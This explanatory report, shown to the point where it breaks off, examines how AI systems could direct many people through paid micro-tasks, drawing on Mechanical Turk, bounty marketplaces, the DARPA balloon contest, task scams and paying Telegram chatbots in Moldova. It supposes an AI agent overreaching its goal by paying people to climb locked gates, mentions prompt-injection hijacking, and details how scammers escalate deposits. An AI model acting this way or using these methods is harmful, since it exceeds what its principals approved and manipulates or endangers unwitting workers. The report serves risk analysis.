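# How AI systems could direct large numbers of people through paid micro-tasks

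## What it means for an AI system to direct many people

An AI system directs many people when it gets each of them to do one small part of a plan that only the system, or whoever runs it, knows in full. It might pay them, persuade them or simply ask. Nobody has to obey, and those who take part would probably not describe themselves as following orders.

Suppose, as a harmless example, that a company wants to know what the shops in a city look like from the street. It offers two dollars for a photograph of one shop front, and a thousand people each take one on the way home. The company spends two thousand dollars and gets a map of the shops, though each photographer knows only about the shop they photographed. The company lies to nobody and may mention the map in its notice, but no photographer can tell from a single picture whether it is correcting delivery addresses, looking for empty premises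 to rent or counting a rival's branches. An AI system could do all of the company's work, including choosing the shops, writing the notices, checking the pictures and sending the money.

Each photograph here is a micro-task, a small, self-contained job that takes minutes and pays by the piece. Compartmentalisation means dividing work so that no participant sees enough of it to recognise the whole. Intelligence services do this deliberately, but in the shop-front case it was an unintended result of splitting up the job.

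### How paid micro-tasks work

Online piecework took its shape from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that opened in 2005. It closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its closure notice, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Amazon named the marketplace after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden in its cabinet.

The person, organisation or program that posts a task and pays for it is the requester, and the person who does it is the worker. A requester on Mechanical Turk began by splitting a job into micro-tasks. *Amazon Mechanical Turk core concepts*, from AWS, the Amazon division that ran the service, gives the example of a project to categorise 10,000 images, which becomes 10,000 micro-tasks that hundreds of workers can share. For each task, the requester set a reward, a time limit and the number of people who could do it. Giving several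 people the same question cost more, but it let the requester compare their answers.

A worker accepted a task from the list, which started a timer. If the time ran out, the task went back on the list for somebody else. Otherwise the worker submitted an answer, which on Mechanical Turk was usually the only proof that the work had been done. For example, if the task was to identify the colour of a car in a photo, the worker typed the colour.

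Requesters who hire people for tasks away from a screen need proof that the work was done. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 public offers of paid tasks, or bounties, from May 2026. All but one were on RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. Requesters wanted written confirmation in 57.8% of the listings, a photo in 37.1%, something that identified the individual worker in 30.9% and evidence of location in 10.7%. The listings don't show what workers actually sent in, but they suggest that proving a task was done can mean giving a stranger personal information. A photo of a shop front, for example, can show where the worker was that day.

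Requesters, not Amazon, judged the work submitted on Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to the service's *FAQs* for workers, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject each submission, and payment followed approval. If the requester did nothing, the system approved the work automatically. The reward was often only a few cents, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*. A worker who thought a rejection unfair could write to the requester, who might not reply. On some other marketplaces, a third party holds the payment in escrow until the requester accepts the task as done. Escrow shows the worker that the money exists, but it does not settle who decides whether the work was good enough.

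Approvals also formed a reputation that requesters could use to choose workers. AWS's *Selecting eligible workers* lists approval percentage and number of approved tasks among the standard filters for restricting a task. A worker could therefore lose future jobs, as well as a few cents, because of a careless rejection. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes as someone who relied on the site for full-time work and later became an organiser for Turkopticon, a worker-run advocacy group. Turkopticon dealt with complaints including mass rejections of finished work, suspensions by faulty algorithms, and bans on people just for sharing an internet address with another worker, sometimes a relative in the same house.

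Amazon's rules barred workers from sharing a task's content or their answers with anyone except the requester, unless they were reporting abuse to Amazon. This is reasonable for a survey, where leaked questions spoil the results. But it also meant that a thousand people who might together have worked out what they were building had agreed not to discuss their tasks with each other. Workers did talk, though. Most of those Kauffman encountered learned of the site's closure from other workers, in online groups and forums, before Amazon's email reached them.

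Requesters could automate most of this, including posting tasks, collecting answers and approving payments, so software has long assigned work to people. But a person decided what the work was. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, see this as the part that changes. An AI agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a payment account) can specify the task, select the worker and use the result, with no human overseeing the purpose of the work.

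### How software reaches people

An AI system can direct many people by buying work on a marketplace, recruiting through messaging apps, or asking the users it already serves. These methods differ in who finds the people, who handles the payments, and who else can see what is happening.

People on a marketplace are already looking for work. The operator handles payment and lends the requester some credibility. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that security planners have usually assumed that anyone who wants human accomplices must find them slowly, through personal contacts, encrypted chats or dark web forums. A public marketplace that accepts orders from software removes much of that delay. However, the operator can read every listing and refuse any of them, though it may not check.

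Messaging apps have no such operator between requester and worker. The requester has to find people, convince them that a stranger will really pay them, and get the money to them. This is a lot of work for a human recruiter but less for a chatbot, which can hold thousands of conversations at once. In Moldova, chatbots paid people for political work in 2024 and 2025. A requester can also combine the two routes by advertising on a marketplace and then moving the conversation to a messaging app, where the marketplace's operator can't see it.

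An AI assistant that directs its own users does not need to recruit them, because they already come to it, many of them for advice. They may see a request from it as another suggestion, and it may not need to pay them.

AI systems could reach a very large number of people this way. At a press briefing on its personal AI agents, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg story summarised on December 3, 2026 in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February, and by the end of July the company was reporting more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and Claude have users too, but many must be the same people, so adding up the companies' totals would overstate how many individuals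 use an assistant.

For comparison, Mechanical Turk had over 500,000 registered workers, equal to one in 2,400 weekly ChatGPT users, and a small fraction of the workers did most of the tasks. But those workers had signed up to do tasks for strangers, which people who use ChatGPT have not. How many of them would act on a request from ChatGPT would have to be measured and can't be inferred from the number of users.

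### Whose purpose the work serves

Suppose the shop-front map turns out to be for something bad. The bad intention could have come from three places.

A person may be misusing the system. For example, a gang of burglars could have an AI agent pay people to photograph shops so that the gang can see which ones have shutters. Mehta and Deshkumar describe this kind of misuse as a human supplying the intent and leaving the automation to software, and they found direct evidence of such people on the marketplace they studied.

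The company that runs the system could also be the one directing people. The marketplace study's threat model leaves out this possibility, which is reasonable for a marketplace where outsiders place the orders, but less so for an assistant with a billion users. The company decides how the assistant behaves towards all of them at once and can see the combined result, which no user can. It also operates the usual protections against misuse, such as monitoring and account bans, which were never designed to stop the company itself.

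In other cases, nobody intends any harm, but an AI agent pursues its goal in a way that no one approved. For example, a user might ask for a complete map, and the agent might offer twenty dollars to anyone who will climb over locked gates to reach the shops behind them. Mehta and Deshkumar classify this adversary as "partially observed" because they found postings that looked like an agent's own work but could not rule out a human behind the account. They also consider agents hijacked through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads, but they saw no instance of this. A hijacked agent belongs with misuse because a person supplies the intent, even though that person is a stranger to the agent's owner.

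The distinction matters mostly for choosing remedies. Vetting customers may keep the burglars out, but it does nothing about a company with harmful plans of its own. If an agent overreaches, the remedy is to limit what it can spend and order without a human's consent. The photographer cannot tell these situations apart, because the notice is the same in each, offering two dollars for one picture of one shop. Mehta and Deshkumar give a real example, a request to check an organisation's opening hours, which looks innocent however the answer will be used.

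### Coordination and manipulation

Coordination means organizing many people's actions to produce a combined result. Employers, charities and film crews all do this, and the people involved don't need to know the whole plan. Few people on a film set, for example, have read the full script. Manipulation is influence through deception, pressure or the exploitation of weaknesses, rather than through reasons or openly stated payment. Openly paid work for a stated purpose is therefore not manipulation, however many people take part and even if a machine wrote the instructions. For example, a photographer who knows that a mapping firm pays two dollars a picture has enough information to refuse.

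Hiding the purpose or the requester can turn the same job into manipulation, but it does not always do so. Market researchers routinely leave a client's name out of a questionnaire because it would bias the answers, and few respondents would mind. A workable test is whether the missing fact would have changed the worker's decision. If the burglars advertise their survey as a delivery map, they clearly fail this test. Cases where the requester says nothing about the purpose are common and harder to judge. Kauffman (2026), in *Done Data Work?*, discusses a report by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on Appen, a firm that contracts with nearly a million data workers. Many of these workers, a large number of them in Kenya, had been working for the United States military without knowing it, and so contributed to systems for surveilling other countries. They were unwitting participants, people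 who do a task without knowing its real purpose or who ordered it. This happened through ordinary subcontracting, with no AI system in charge, and very likely some of the workers would have turned the work down had they known.

Openness has limits as a defence. Kauffman turned to Mechanical Turk after an illness made working from home a necessity, and rejects the idea that workers in that position simply chose low pay. This complaint is more about bargaining power than deception, but it bears on the definition because someone with no other income can fully understand an offer and still be unable to decline it. An open scheme can also be a bad one, since a requester can pay people to do something plainly illegal without manipulating anyone, if everyone involved knows it is illegal.

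### Five questions for any such scheme

The same questions apply whether the requester is a person, a company or an AI agent:

- Who pays, and through whom? Money has to reach every participant, and it tends to leave records. Where nobody pays, something else must do the work of the payment.
- Why do people comply? The reward may be enough by itself. Otherwise they need some reason to trust the requester, or to care about the cause.
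- What do they know? They may understand the task but not its purpose, or the purpose but not who ordered it or how many others are taking part.
- How does the requester check the work? Paying a thousand strangers is easy compared with finding out which of them did what they were paid for.
- How does the scheme fail, or who finds it out?

For the shop-front map, the answers are simple. The company pays, two dollars is a fair price for a minute's detour, and the photographers know as much about the project as they want to. The company can check a doubtful picture by sending a second person to the same shop. It will still get some old photographs copied from the internet, and no photographs of shops in districts where none of its workers live. If the company wanted to hide the map's purpose, it would also run the risk that two photographers meet outside the same shop and discuss who wanted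 the pictures.

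## The DARPA balloon contest of 2009: paying people to recruit others

The company in the shop-front example got no pictures from districts where none of its workers lived. A requester can close such gaps by paying people to recruit others. The best-documented case is a contest that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran on December 5, 2009.

DARPA moored ten red weather balloons in public places across the United States and offered $40,000 to whoever first reported the positions of all ten. According to DARPA's project report (2010), a senior analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had called the task "impossible" by conventional methods. The organisers were prepared to keep the contest open for up to a week, but a team from MIT won in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

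The MIT team had heard about the contest only a few days before. Its own account, *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010; published in Science in 2011), puts the number of recruits at almost 4,400 in about 36 hours. DARPA's report gives almost 5,400, and *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* (Tang and colleagues, 2011) gives more than 5,000.

### The payment rule

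The team set aside $4,000 of the prize for each balloon. It promised $2,000 to the first person who sent in the right coordinates, $1,000 to whoever had invited that person, $500 to whoever had invited the inviter, and so on up the chain. Every member got a personal web link to share, so the team could see who had recruited whom. The money would come out of the prize, so the team would owe nothing if somebody else won.

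Tang and colleagues give an example with four people. Alice joins and emails her link to Bob. Bob posts his own link on Facebook, where Carol sees it. Carol puts a link on Twitter, and Dave joins through it and then spots a balloon.

| Person | Part in the chain | Payment | Left of the $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | Found the balloon | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Carol | Invited Dave | $1,000 | $1,000 |
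| Bob | Invited Carol | $500 | $500 |
| Alice | Invited Bob | $250 | $250 |

The last $250 goes to charity. Each payment is half of the money remaining, so a chain of r people costs 4,000 × (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^r) = 4,000 × (1 − 1/2^r) dollars. That is $3,750 for four people and less than $4,000 for a chain of any length. The team could therefore promise rewards to everyone who joined without knowing how many there would be.

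### Why it pays to pass the message on

Offering the finder the full $4,000 would have cost about the same, but it would have given people a reason to keep quiet, since anyone they told might beat them to the balloon. MIT's rule paid $1,000 to the person who had invited the finder. The rule also gave people abroad a reason to take part, although they could not see a balloon themselves. About a third of the tweets spreading word of the team came from outside the United States, according to Tang and colleagues.

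Recruiting is less obviously profitable if your friends will only search the places you would have searched anyway. Pickard and colleagues analyse this worst case, in which the existing members are certain to find the balloon and each newcomer only lowers everyone else's chance of being the finder. Suppose there are three members, two of whom could each invite one friend. If nobody invites anyone, each member has a one in three chance of $2,000, worth about $667 on average. If one of the two invites a friend, that member has a one in four chance of $2,000 and a one in four chance of $1,000, worth $750 in total, while the other two members drop to $500 each. If both invite their friends, each of those two expects $600.

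Inviting is therefore the better choice whatever the other person does, even though both would be better off if neither did it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it gets the requester more searchers for the same money. For larger groups, Pickard and colleagues prove that inviting everyone you know is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by holding back while the others recruit. Their proof requires that no person can expect to bring in more than half of all the recruits.

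### Selfish middlemen and false names

Kleinberg and Raghavan had studied a harder version of the problem in 2005. In their model, called a query incentive network, someone who needs an answer offers a reward to acquaintances, who keep part of it and offer the rest to their own acquaintances, until the question reaches somebody who knows. Everyone along the way wants to keep as much as possible, so the reward can run out before the question reaches that person. Kleinberg and Raghavan found that if people can each pass the question to more than two others on average, the reward needed rises only slowly as the answer gets rarer. Below two, it rises very steeply, even where the network is large enough for the question to reach someone who knows. *On Threshold Behavior in Query Incentive Networks*, by Arcaute, Kirsch and colleagues, later examined this threshold in more detail.

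MIT avoided this problem by fixing the shares itself, so the middlemen had nothing to negotiate. In *Finding red balloons with split contracts*, Cebrián, Coviello and colleagues (2012) went back to letting the middlemen choose what to offer, but as a share of whatever they would receive instead of a fixed sum. These contracts are more robust to selfishness than fixed-sum offers.

Neither arrangement stops people from cheating with false names. Dave could sign up two invented people, one below the other, and report his balloon under the last name. He would collect $2,000, $1,000 and $500, while Carol, who invited him, would get $250 instead of $1,000. Chen and colleagues proved in 2013 that split contracts can't prevent this, according to *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (2020).

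Pickard and colleagues saw no successful case of it in the balloon contest, which may have ended too quickly for anyone to spot the opportunity. It did happen in a later contest to find five "knights" in British parks. Alstott, Madnick and Velu used the same halving rule there, with £1,000 for the finder, as described in *Homophily and the Speed of Social Mobilization* (2014). One man who found a knight had his wife join his team and report the find so that both got a reward, according to *Bursting a Few Balloons Regarding the Famous DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* in Communications of the ACM.

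### How much of the success was due to the rule

The recruits formed 845 separate trees, each starting with somebody who had joined the team without a member's invitation. The largest tree had 602 people. On average, each member brought in only 0.8 others. When that average is below one, each generation of recruits tends to be smaller than the last, and recruitment dies out unless new people keep arriving from elsewhere. The payment rule multiplied the number of arrivals by about five, but it did not make recruitment self-sustaining. Pickard and colleagues cite an earlier newsletter campaign with rewards for recommendations, in which the average was 0.26. A newsletter is much less exciting to recommend than a national treasure hunt, so the payment rule doesn't explain the whole difference.

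Many of the new arrivals probably came because of the news coverage. DARPA concluded that MIT and the runner-up, a team from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, had far more media exposure than the other teams but no clear advantage in strategy or execution. Georgia Tech's team offered its helpers no money, pledged the prize to the American Red Cross, and found nine balloons with the help of about 1,400 people. George Hotz, a hacker with almost 50,000 Twitter followers, announced his effort an hour before the start and located eight, half of them by trading with other teams. Spot Big Red promised to pay for reports, as MIT did, but got no press coverage and found one balloon.

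Some of the finders may have come across a balloon by chance and joined the MIT team afterwards. The Communications of the ACM article describes how a passer-by could ask the DARPA attendant what was going on, receive a certificate with the exact coordinates, look up the contest online and discover that MIT was still recruiting. Members of the MIT team noticed that some winners had signed up just before reporting their find. Nobody interviewed the finders, so it is unclear how common this was. If it was common, the promise of $2,000 mainly attracted people who already knew where a balloon was. This would be less useful in a search for a fugitive, because no official would be standing nearby to tell passers-by about the search and confirm the location.

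### Telling real sightings from false ones

MIT received more than 200 reports, of which only 30 to 40 were accurate. Some people had mistaken another red balloon for one of DARPA's, but rival teams also had a reason to lie. Someone flew a decoy in Royal Oak, Michigan, with a fake DARPA official beside it.

The team had no time to build software to detect false reports, so it relied on people to look for inconsistencies. People who had seen the same real balloon described its position slightly differently, by address, crossroads or landmark, while a batch of fake reports tended to give exactly the same position. One report of a balloon in Florida came from an internet address near Los Angeles. Photographs were useful because DARPA had not announced that every balloon would have an attendant and a DARPA banner, and most forgers left them out. Only someone who had been there knew what a photo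 should show, which made it better evidence than it usually is on a marketplace like RentAHuman. Georgia Tech's team telephoned the people who sent in sightings or, if that failed, nearby businesses.

### Sabotage in the Shredder Challenge

In 2011 DARPA offered $50,000 for reassembling five shredded documents. Manuel Cebrian, who had been on the winning balloon team, entered with the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan. They put the scraps on an online board where anybody could drag them into place, and promised to share the prize with the people who helped. The crowd finished three documents in five days and ranked third among 9,000 competitors. Somebody then began to pull the fourth document apart. Rahwan describes the contest in *How Crowdsourcing Turned On Me* (Nautilus, 2014).

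The team reversed the damage and blocked each type of attack as it appeared, but the attacker kept switching to new ones, such as piling the scraps on top of each other. Before the first attack, 342 people had made 39,299 moves on the fourth document over 38 hours. One attacker undid their work with 416 moves in about an hour. The team could restore the board from a backup, but no new helpers joined after the attacks, and the existing ones worked much more slowly. The team finished sixth, and the contest was won by three people who used their own software and no crowd. In an anonymous email, the attacker admitted being on a competing team and called crowdsourcing "basically cheating".

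In *Crowdsourcing Dilemma*, Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues (2013) argue that contest organisers should expect this sort of behaviour. In their model, two rivals compete for one prize and are close enough that an attack could put the weaker one ahead. The weaker rival gains from attacking only if the stronger one doesn't attack too, and the stronger one attacks only to protect its lead. Neither has a fixed best choice, so each attacks with some probability. If an attack costs 10% of the prize, the stronger rival attacks 90% of the time and the weaker one 10%. If it costs 90%, the figures are reversed. The expected number of attacks is one in both cases, and making attacks expensive mostly helps the weaker side.

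In the model, limiting the damage an attack can do works better than making attacks harder to carry out. The two DARPA contests differ in how much damage was possible. A false balloon report wastes a team's time but leaves the true reports intact, while one person with access to a shared puzzle can ruin everybody's work. The model assumes a rival competing for a prize, and a requester who isn't in a contest may have fewer enemies.

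### The Tag Challenge and later attempts

Cebrian and Rahwan tried the method on moving targets in the Tag Challenge, which the US State Department sponsored. On March 31, 2012, five actors playing jewel thieves walked around Stockholm, London, Bratislava, New York and Washington for twelve hours. Competitors had to find and photograph each one, guided only by a mug shot released that morning. *Targeted social mobilization in a global manhunt* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2013) reports that their team won by catching three of the five, although none of its members was based in any of the five cities.

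This time people knew where help was needed and aimed their messages there. By the end, about 46% of the Twitter messages in the analysis addressed a particular user in one of the target cities. If messages had followed the normal traffic between the world's cities, the figure would have been about 5%. Rutherford and colleagues estimate that people aimed their messages at least 30% of the time and became more selective as the deadline approached. They also infer that, besides the registered members, there were many "passive recruits" who had heard of the hunt and would report a sighting but would not sign up or invite anyone.

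Opponents also ran a smear campaign against this team on Twitter, according to Naroditskiy and colleagues. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020) reports that they sabotaged the team's platform and impersonated the team on social media as well. The paper reviews ten such challenges. Two of them, one in intelligence and one in health, struggled to attract people because of privacy concerns. In another, FiftyNifty in 2017, participants recruited friends across all fifty states to contact their political representatives. The paper simulates this recruitment on Facebook friendship data, assuming that some people refuse invitations from supporters of the other party. The simulated campaign fails to reach every state more often as more people refuse. Wyoming is the hardest state to reach when the campaign starts among Democrats in Massachusetts.

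### A public goal and willing participants

The people who looked for balloons knew who was running the contest, what it was for and what they might earn. The work was divided among thousands of people, but it wasn't compartmentalised, because anyone could read the whole plan. Money wasn't their only motive. Split evenly among the 4,400 recruits, the prize would have paid about nine dollars each, and most of them got nothing. After interviewing competitors, DARPA thought that the fun of the game may have mattered as much as the prize, and proposed running a similar contest without a prize to find out.

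The sponsor's reputation also helped. Rutherford and colleagues recommend that a prestigious public institution back such challenges, because this encourages people to take part. The sponsor's reputation matters especially when members recruit their own friends, since an invitation is also an endorsement. The MIT team suspected that its method would work only if people felt they were supporting a good cause, and that any doubt about the purpose would make them reluctant to join, let alone involve their friends. DARPA did not know whether greed alone could drive such recruitment for a harmful purpose, and could only "hope that it would experience significant transmission friction".

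## Task scams: how small payments build trust

DARPA's reputation gave people a reason to trust that the balloon prize would be paid. Someone who offers work to strangers by text message has no such reputation, but can build trust by paying them a few dollars straight away. Criminals do this in task scams, where they pay people for small online jobs and then require them to put in their own money to collect what they have supposedly earned.

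### From the first message to the deposit

According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2024), these scams typically begin with an unexpected text or WhatsApp message that offers online work but gives no details. The work is easy, such as liking videos or rating pictures of products, and often comes in sets of forty. An app shows a commission for every click, and many victims report getting small payouts at first. Later, the scammers tell them to make a deposit so they can complete the next set and withdraw their balance. Victims expect to get the deposit back along with the commission, but the balance is fake and the deposit is not returned.

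OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes how one group, probably based in Cambodia, ran such a scam. A "recruiter" advertised remote work at rates such as $300 a day for a few hours. A "mentor" then trained each person, usually on Telegram, with a practice account where earnings rose quickly as the person completed 25 to 35 reviews a day. Next, the person got a "special" review with a bigger bonus, which the mentor said was rare, and then had to pay an "activation fee" to withdraw the money. The mentor urged some people to borrow the fee from friends or family. The scammers told people who refused that they would lose their earnings and that other workers were more efficient. When someone paid, the scammers made excuses and asked for more.

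The supposed job was to post five-star reviews for luxury brands. Most people who accepted it probably knew they were praising things they had never bought, and the FTC warns that paying for such ratings is illegal. The promise of good pay was apparently enough to make some people do something slightly dishonest for a stranger, well before anyone asked them for a deposit.

The scammers had no use for the reviews, so they didn't need to check whether anybody had done the work properly. Ordinary requesters spend much of their time on this checking.

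### Reports and losses

The FTC estimates that about 20,000 people reported task scams in the first half of 2024, compared with about 5,000 in all of 2023. Its staff read a random sample of 500 job scam reports for each year and applied the share of task scams to that year's total. The share was 38.8% in the first half of 2024 and 5.6% in 2023, and the sample for 2020 contained none. The 2024 share has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the number of reports for early 2024 was probably between 18,000 and 22,000. The number of victims must be much higher, because in a study the FTC cites, only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau.

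The figures for losses are less specific, since they cover all job scams, including fake recruiters who steal bank details.

| Period | Kind of fraud | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Job and employment agency scams | $90 million |
| 2023 | Job and employment agency scams | $286 million |
| January to June 2024 | Job and employment agency scams | $223 million |
| All of 2024 | Job scams | $513 million |
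| January to June 2025 | Online job scams | almost $300 million |
| October to December 2025 | All business and job opportunity scams | $150.4 million |

The 2024 total comes from the FTC (2025), which counted over 105,000 reports that year, nearly three times as many as in 2020. Another FTC release gives a different figure for the losses, $501 million, perhaps because reports continued to arrive. *FTC data confirms job offer text scams are 4 times more common* (Merritt, 2025) gives the figure for early 2025, when reports were up 19% on the year before.

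The last row is from the television station KJRH, which also reports 25,002 complaints and a median loss of $2,000 for that quarter. Dividing total losses by complaints gives an average of about $6,000, three times the median, so some victims must have lost far more than $2,000. This row covers a broader category than the others, and its quarterly figure can't be compared directly with theirs.

Reports of job scams to the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that takes consumer complaints, doubled in 2025. Its study of employment scams includes more than 600 reports of task-based scams, according to the Daily Herald.

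Many of the people who report job scams are young or live where work is scarce. SmartAsset's *Where job scams happen most* (2026) found that job scams are the most commonly reported fraud among people aged 18 to 34. Nevada had the highest unemployment of any state in 2025 and the highest rate of job scam reports, about 502 per million residents. The six states with the lowest reporting rates all had unemployment well below the national average. This is only a correlation between states, but it makes sense that people who need a job are more likely to answer a vague message about one.

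### Why people pay the deposit

The early payout eases the most obvious worry about a stranger's job offer, that the work will go unpaid. But it is weak evidence of honesty, because a fraudster can afford it as easily as an employer can. If one in a hundred people who get a payout goes on to lose $2,000 to the scammer, the scammer could pay all hundred up to $20 each without losing money, leaving aside other costs.

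The growing balance makes the deposit look like a good bet even to someone who has doubts. Suppose the app shows earnings of $900 and demands a deposit of $200. If the job is real, the victim gets back $1,100. If it is fake, the victim loses $200. Paying is worthwhile on average if the chance that the job is real exceeds 200/1,100, or about 18%. In general, for a deposit *d* and a balance *B*, the chance has to exceed *d*/(*B* + *d*). If the balance is $1,800, the threshold falls to 10%. The scammer can raise the balance at no cost, so the victim only has to think that the job might be real.

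Once the victim has paid, the deposit is a sunk cost, money that is gone whatever they do next. It should not affect their next decision, but people find it hard to stop when stopping means admitting a loss. Task scams make this especially hard because the app shows the lost deposit as part of a balance that one more payment would release. The victim may see the second payment as a way to recover the first.

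Other people's apparent success also builds trust. The FTC reports that scammers often invite hesitant victims to a group chat where fake experienced workers tell newcomers how well they have done. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a similar chat from an investment scam, in which about half a dozen accounts discussed their trades with varying confidence. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block.

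Some supporters are real people. *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025), OpenAI's report on another scam, describes genuine users defending the supposed employers on social media. Press reports suggest that some of these employers charged new recruits a joining fee and used part of it to pay existing recruits. A person who had received such payments could honestly tell a friend that the job paid. Like the MIT balloon team, the scammers encouraged people to recruit others, which got them endorsements they could not have written themselves.

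### The foot-in-the-door effect

Psychologists have studied whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one. Freedman and Fraser reported the original experiments in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). They telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked them a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later, they asked the women to let a team of five or six men into their homes for two hours to list all their household products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of those who received only the large request.

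Two further groups helped separate possible causes. Some women had agreed to answer the questions but were never asked them, and 33.3% accepted the visit. Others had only heard about the survey, and 27.8% accepted. So most of the effect seems to have come from doing the small task rather than from being familiar with the caller.

In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked residents to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Of those who had received no earlier request, 16.7% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a tiny sign about safe driving two weeks before. A small request on a different subject, such as signing a petition to keep California beautiful, raised agreement to nearly half, even though a different person made the second request. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favour begin to see themselves as people who do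 such things.

Later research found a much smaller effect, so the 76% is a poor guide to what a second request will usually achieve. Beaman, Cole and colleagues pooled the available experiments in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983) and concluded that the effect is real but weak. Nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite one. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon reached a similar conclusion about the size of the effect in 1984.

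The foot-in-the-door effect is also hard to apply to task scams because scammers pay for the first step. Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979) found that people who had been paid for a short telephone interview were less likely to agree to a longer one than people who had done the short one unpaid. This fits Freedman and Fraser's explanation, since someone who was paid can put their behaviour down to the money. Task scams therefore probably depend less on a change in self-image than on the payout as evidence and the balance as something to lose. The effect may matter more for the small unpaid steps, such as answering the first message, moving to another app and sitting through the training.

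### What the language models did

The scammers in OpenAI's reports used ChatGPT mostly as a translator. The group with the fake luxury brands translated short messages between Urdu and English. The operators of "Wrong Number" spoke Chinese and used the model to converse in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole, pasting in each message they received and then their reply. The model also wrote job advertisements, including a text message that reached an OpenAI investigator by chance.

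People still chose the scheme, ran the accounts, played the mentor and collected the money. The introductory WhatsApp and Telegram messages in "Wrong Number" don't seem to have come from OpenAI's models, presumably because the scammers could send everyone the same text. In October 2025 OpenAI concluded that most of the scammers it had caught were fitting AI into existing methods, and that all the operations it had banned that year used AI mainly to work faster and on a larger scale.

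OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a later case, "Date Bait", a combined romance and task scam aimed at young men in Indonesia. Paid advertisements for a fake dating agency led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman the target wanted and sent him to Telegram. There he received both automated messages and messages from human workers using ChatGPT, until a mentor began to set "missions" that required larger and larger payments. The scammers decided how much to demand at the final stage, which they called the "kill", and used ChatGPT to include these sums in daily reports.

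The chatbot thus took over first contact, the stage where most conversations lead nowhere. It is unclear how much this increased the scammers' income. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertising was a key driver of engagement. Its evidence that the scammers dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day comes from what the scammers themselves typed into ChatGPT.

The human labour may also be very cheap. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and sometimes asked for deposits to unlock supposed rewards. The network kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. Some of the people typing the messages may therefore have been unable to leave, and a gang that can force people to work has less reason to pay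 for automation.

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. The company is describing its own product, and a scammer who uses ChatGPT once may reach many people. Still, a target who pastes an offer of over $5 for one TikTok like into ChatGPT could learn that some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand likes.

### Most people do not answer

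Task scams show that some people will trust a stranger with their own money after a few easy jobs and a small payment, but not how common such people are. The FTC hears from people who complain, most of whom lost something or nearly did, and not from the far larger number who deleted the message. OpenAI noticed that many targets of the luxury-brand scam were highly sceptical and that the mentors spent some time asking why people had stopped replying, and it inferred that few targets ever paid.

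In a hypothetical example, a gang sends 100,000 messages, 1,000 people answer, and 50 of them deposit $2,000 each. That is 5% of the people who answered but only 0.05% of those who received the message, yet the gang still makes $100,000, or $1 for every message sent. A requester who wants $2 photographs of shop fronts could not recruit this way unless messages were almost free. Even if all 1,000 people who answered sent a photograph, the requester would have to send 100 messages for each one.

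On the other hand, this requester would ask for much less. The deposit is the hardest thing a task scammer asks for, and victims have usually done dozens of tasks by then without objecting. A requester that kept paying people for small tasks would never have to ask for a deposit, and would probably keep many of the workers that a scam loses when it demands one. Once people relied on the pay, the requester could also ask for something other than money, as recruiters for sabotage have done by moving from harmless errands to serious crimes.

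Nobody seems to have tested how much of the trust comes from the payout. Testing this would mean making the same offer to similar people, paying only some of them early, and comparing how many carried on. Without that comparison, researchers can't rule out that the people who stay would have believed the offer anyway.

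## Moldova, 2024 and 2025: chatbots that paid for political work

In Moldova, a political network paid people to campaign, protest and vote, and used chatbots on the messaging app Telegram to sign them up and give them tasks. The network wanted the work done, whereas task scammers pay people small sums in order to take larger ones from them.

On October 20, 2024, Moldovans voted in a presidential election and in a referendum on adding the goal of joining the European Union to the constitution. The network that paid for political work belonged to Ilan Shor, a businessman and former member of parliament who was living in Russia. A Moldovan court had sentenced him in his absence to 15 years in prison for his part in a fraud that took about $1 billion from the country's banks. The authorities had banned his party in 2023 and refused to register his new alliance, the Victory Bloc, for the referendum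 campaign. Shor denies wrongdoing, according to *Moldova police say businessman Shor channelled $24 million to pay off voters* (Dysa, 2024), and wrote that "all payments are legal" (The Moscow Times, 2024).

### What the chatbot offered

Shor announced a chatbot called STOP EU on September 29, 2024, three weeks before the vote, to recruit paid "ambassadors" against the referendum. *Malign interference in Moldova ahead of presidential election and European referendum* (Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, 2024) lists its rates. New users would get 500 lei ($28) for registering and 2,000 lei ($110) for "completing minimal tasks". A Facebook post earned 150 lei ($8), for up to ten posts a month.

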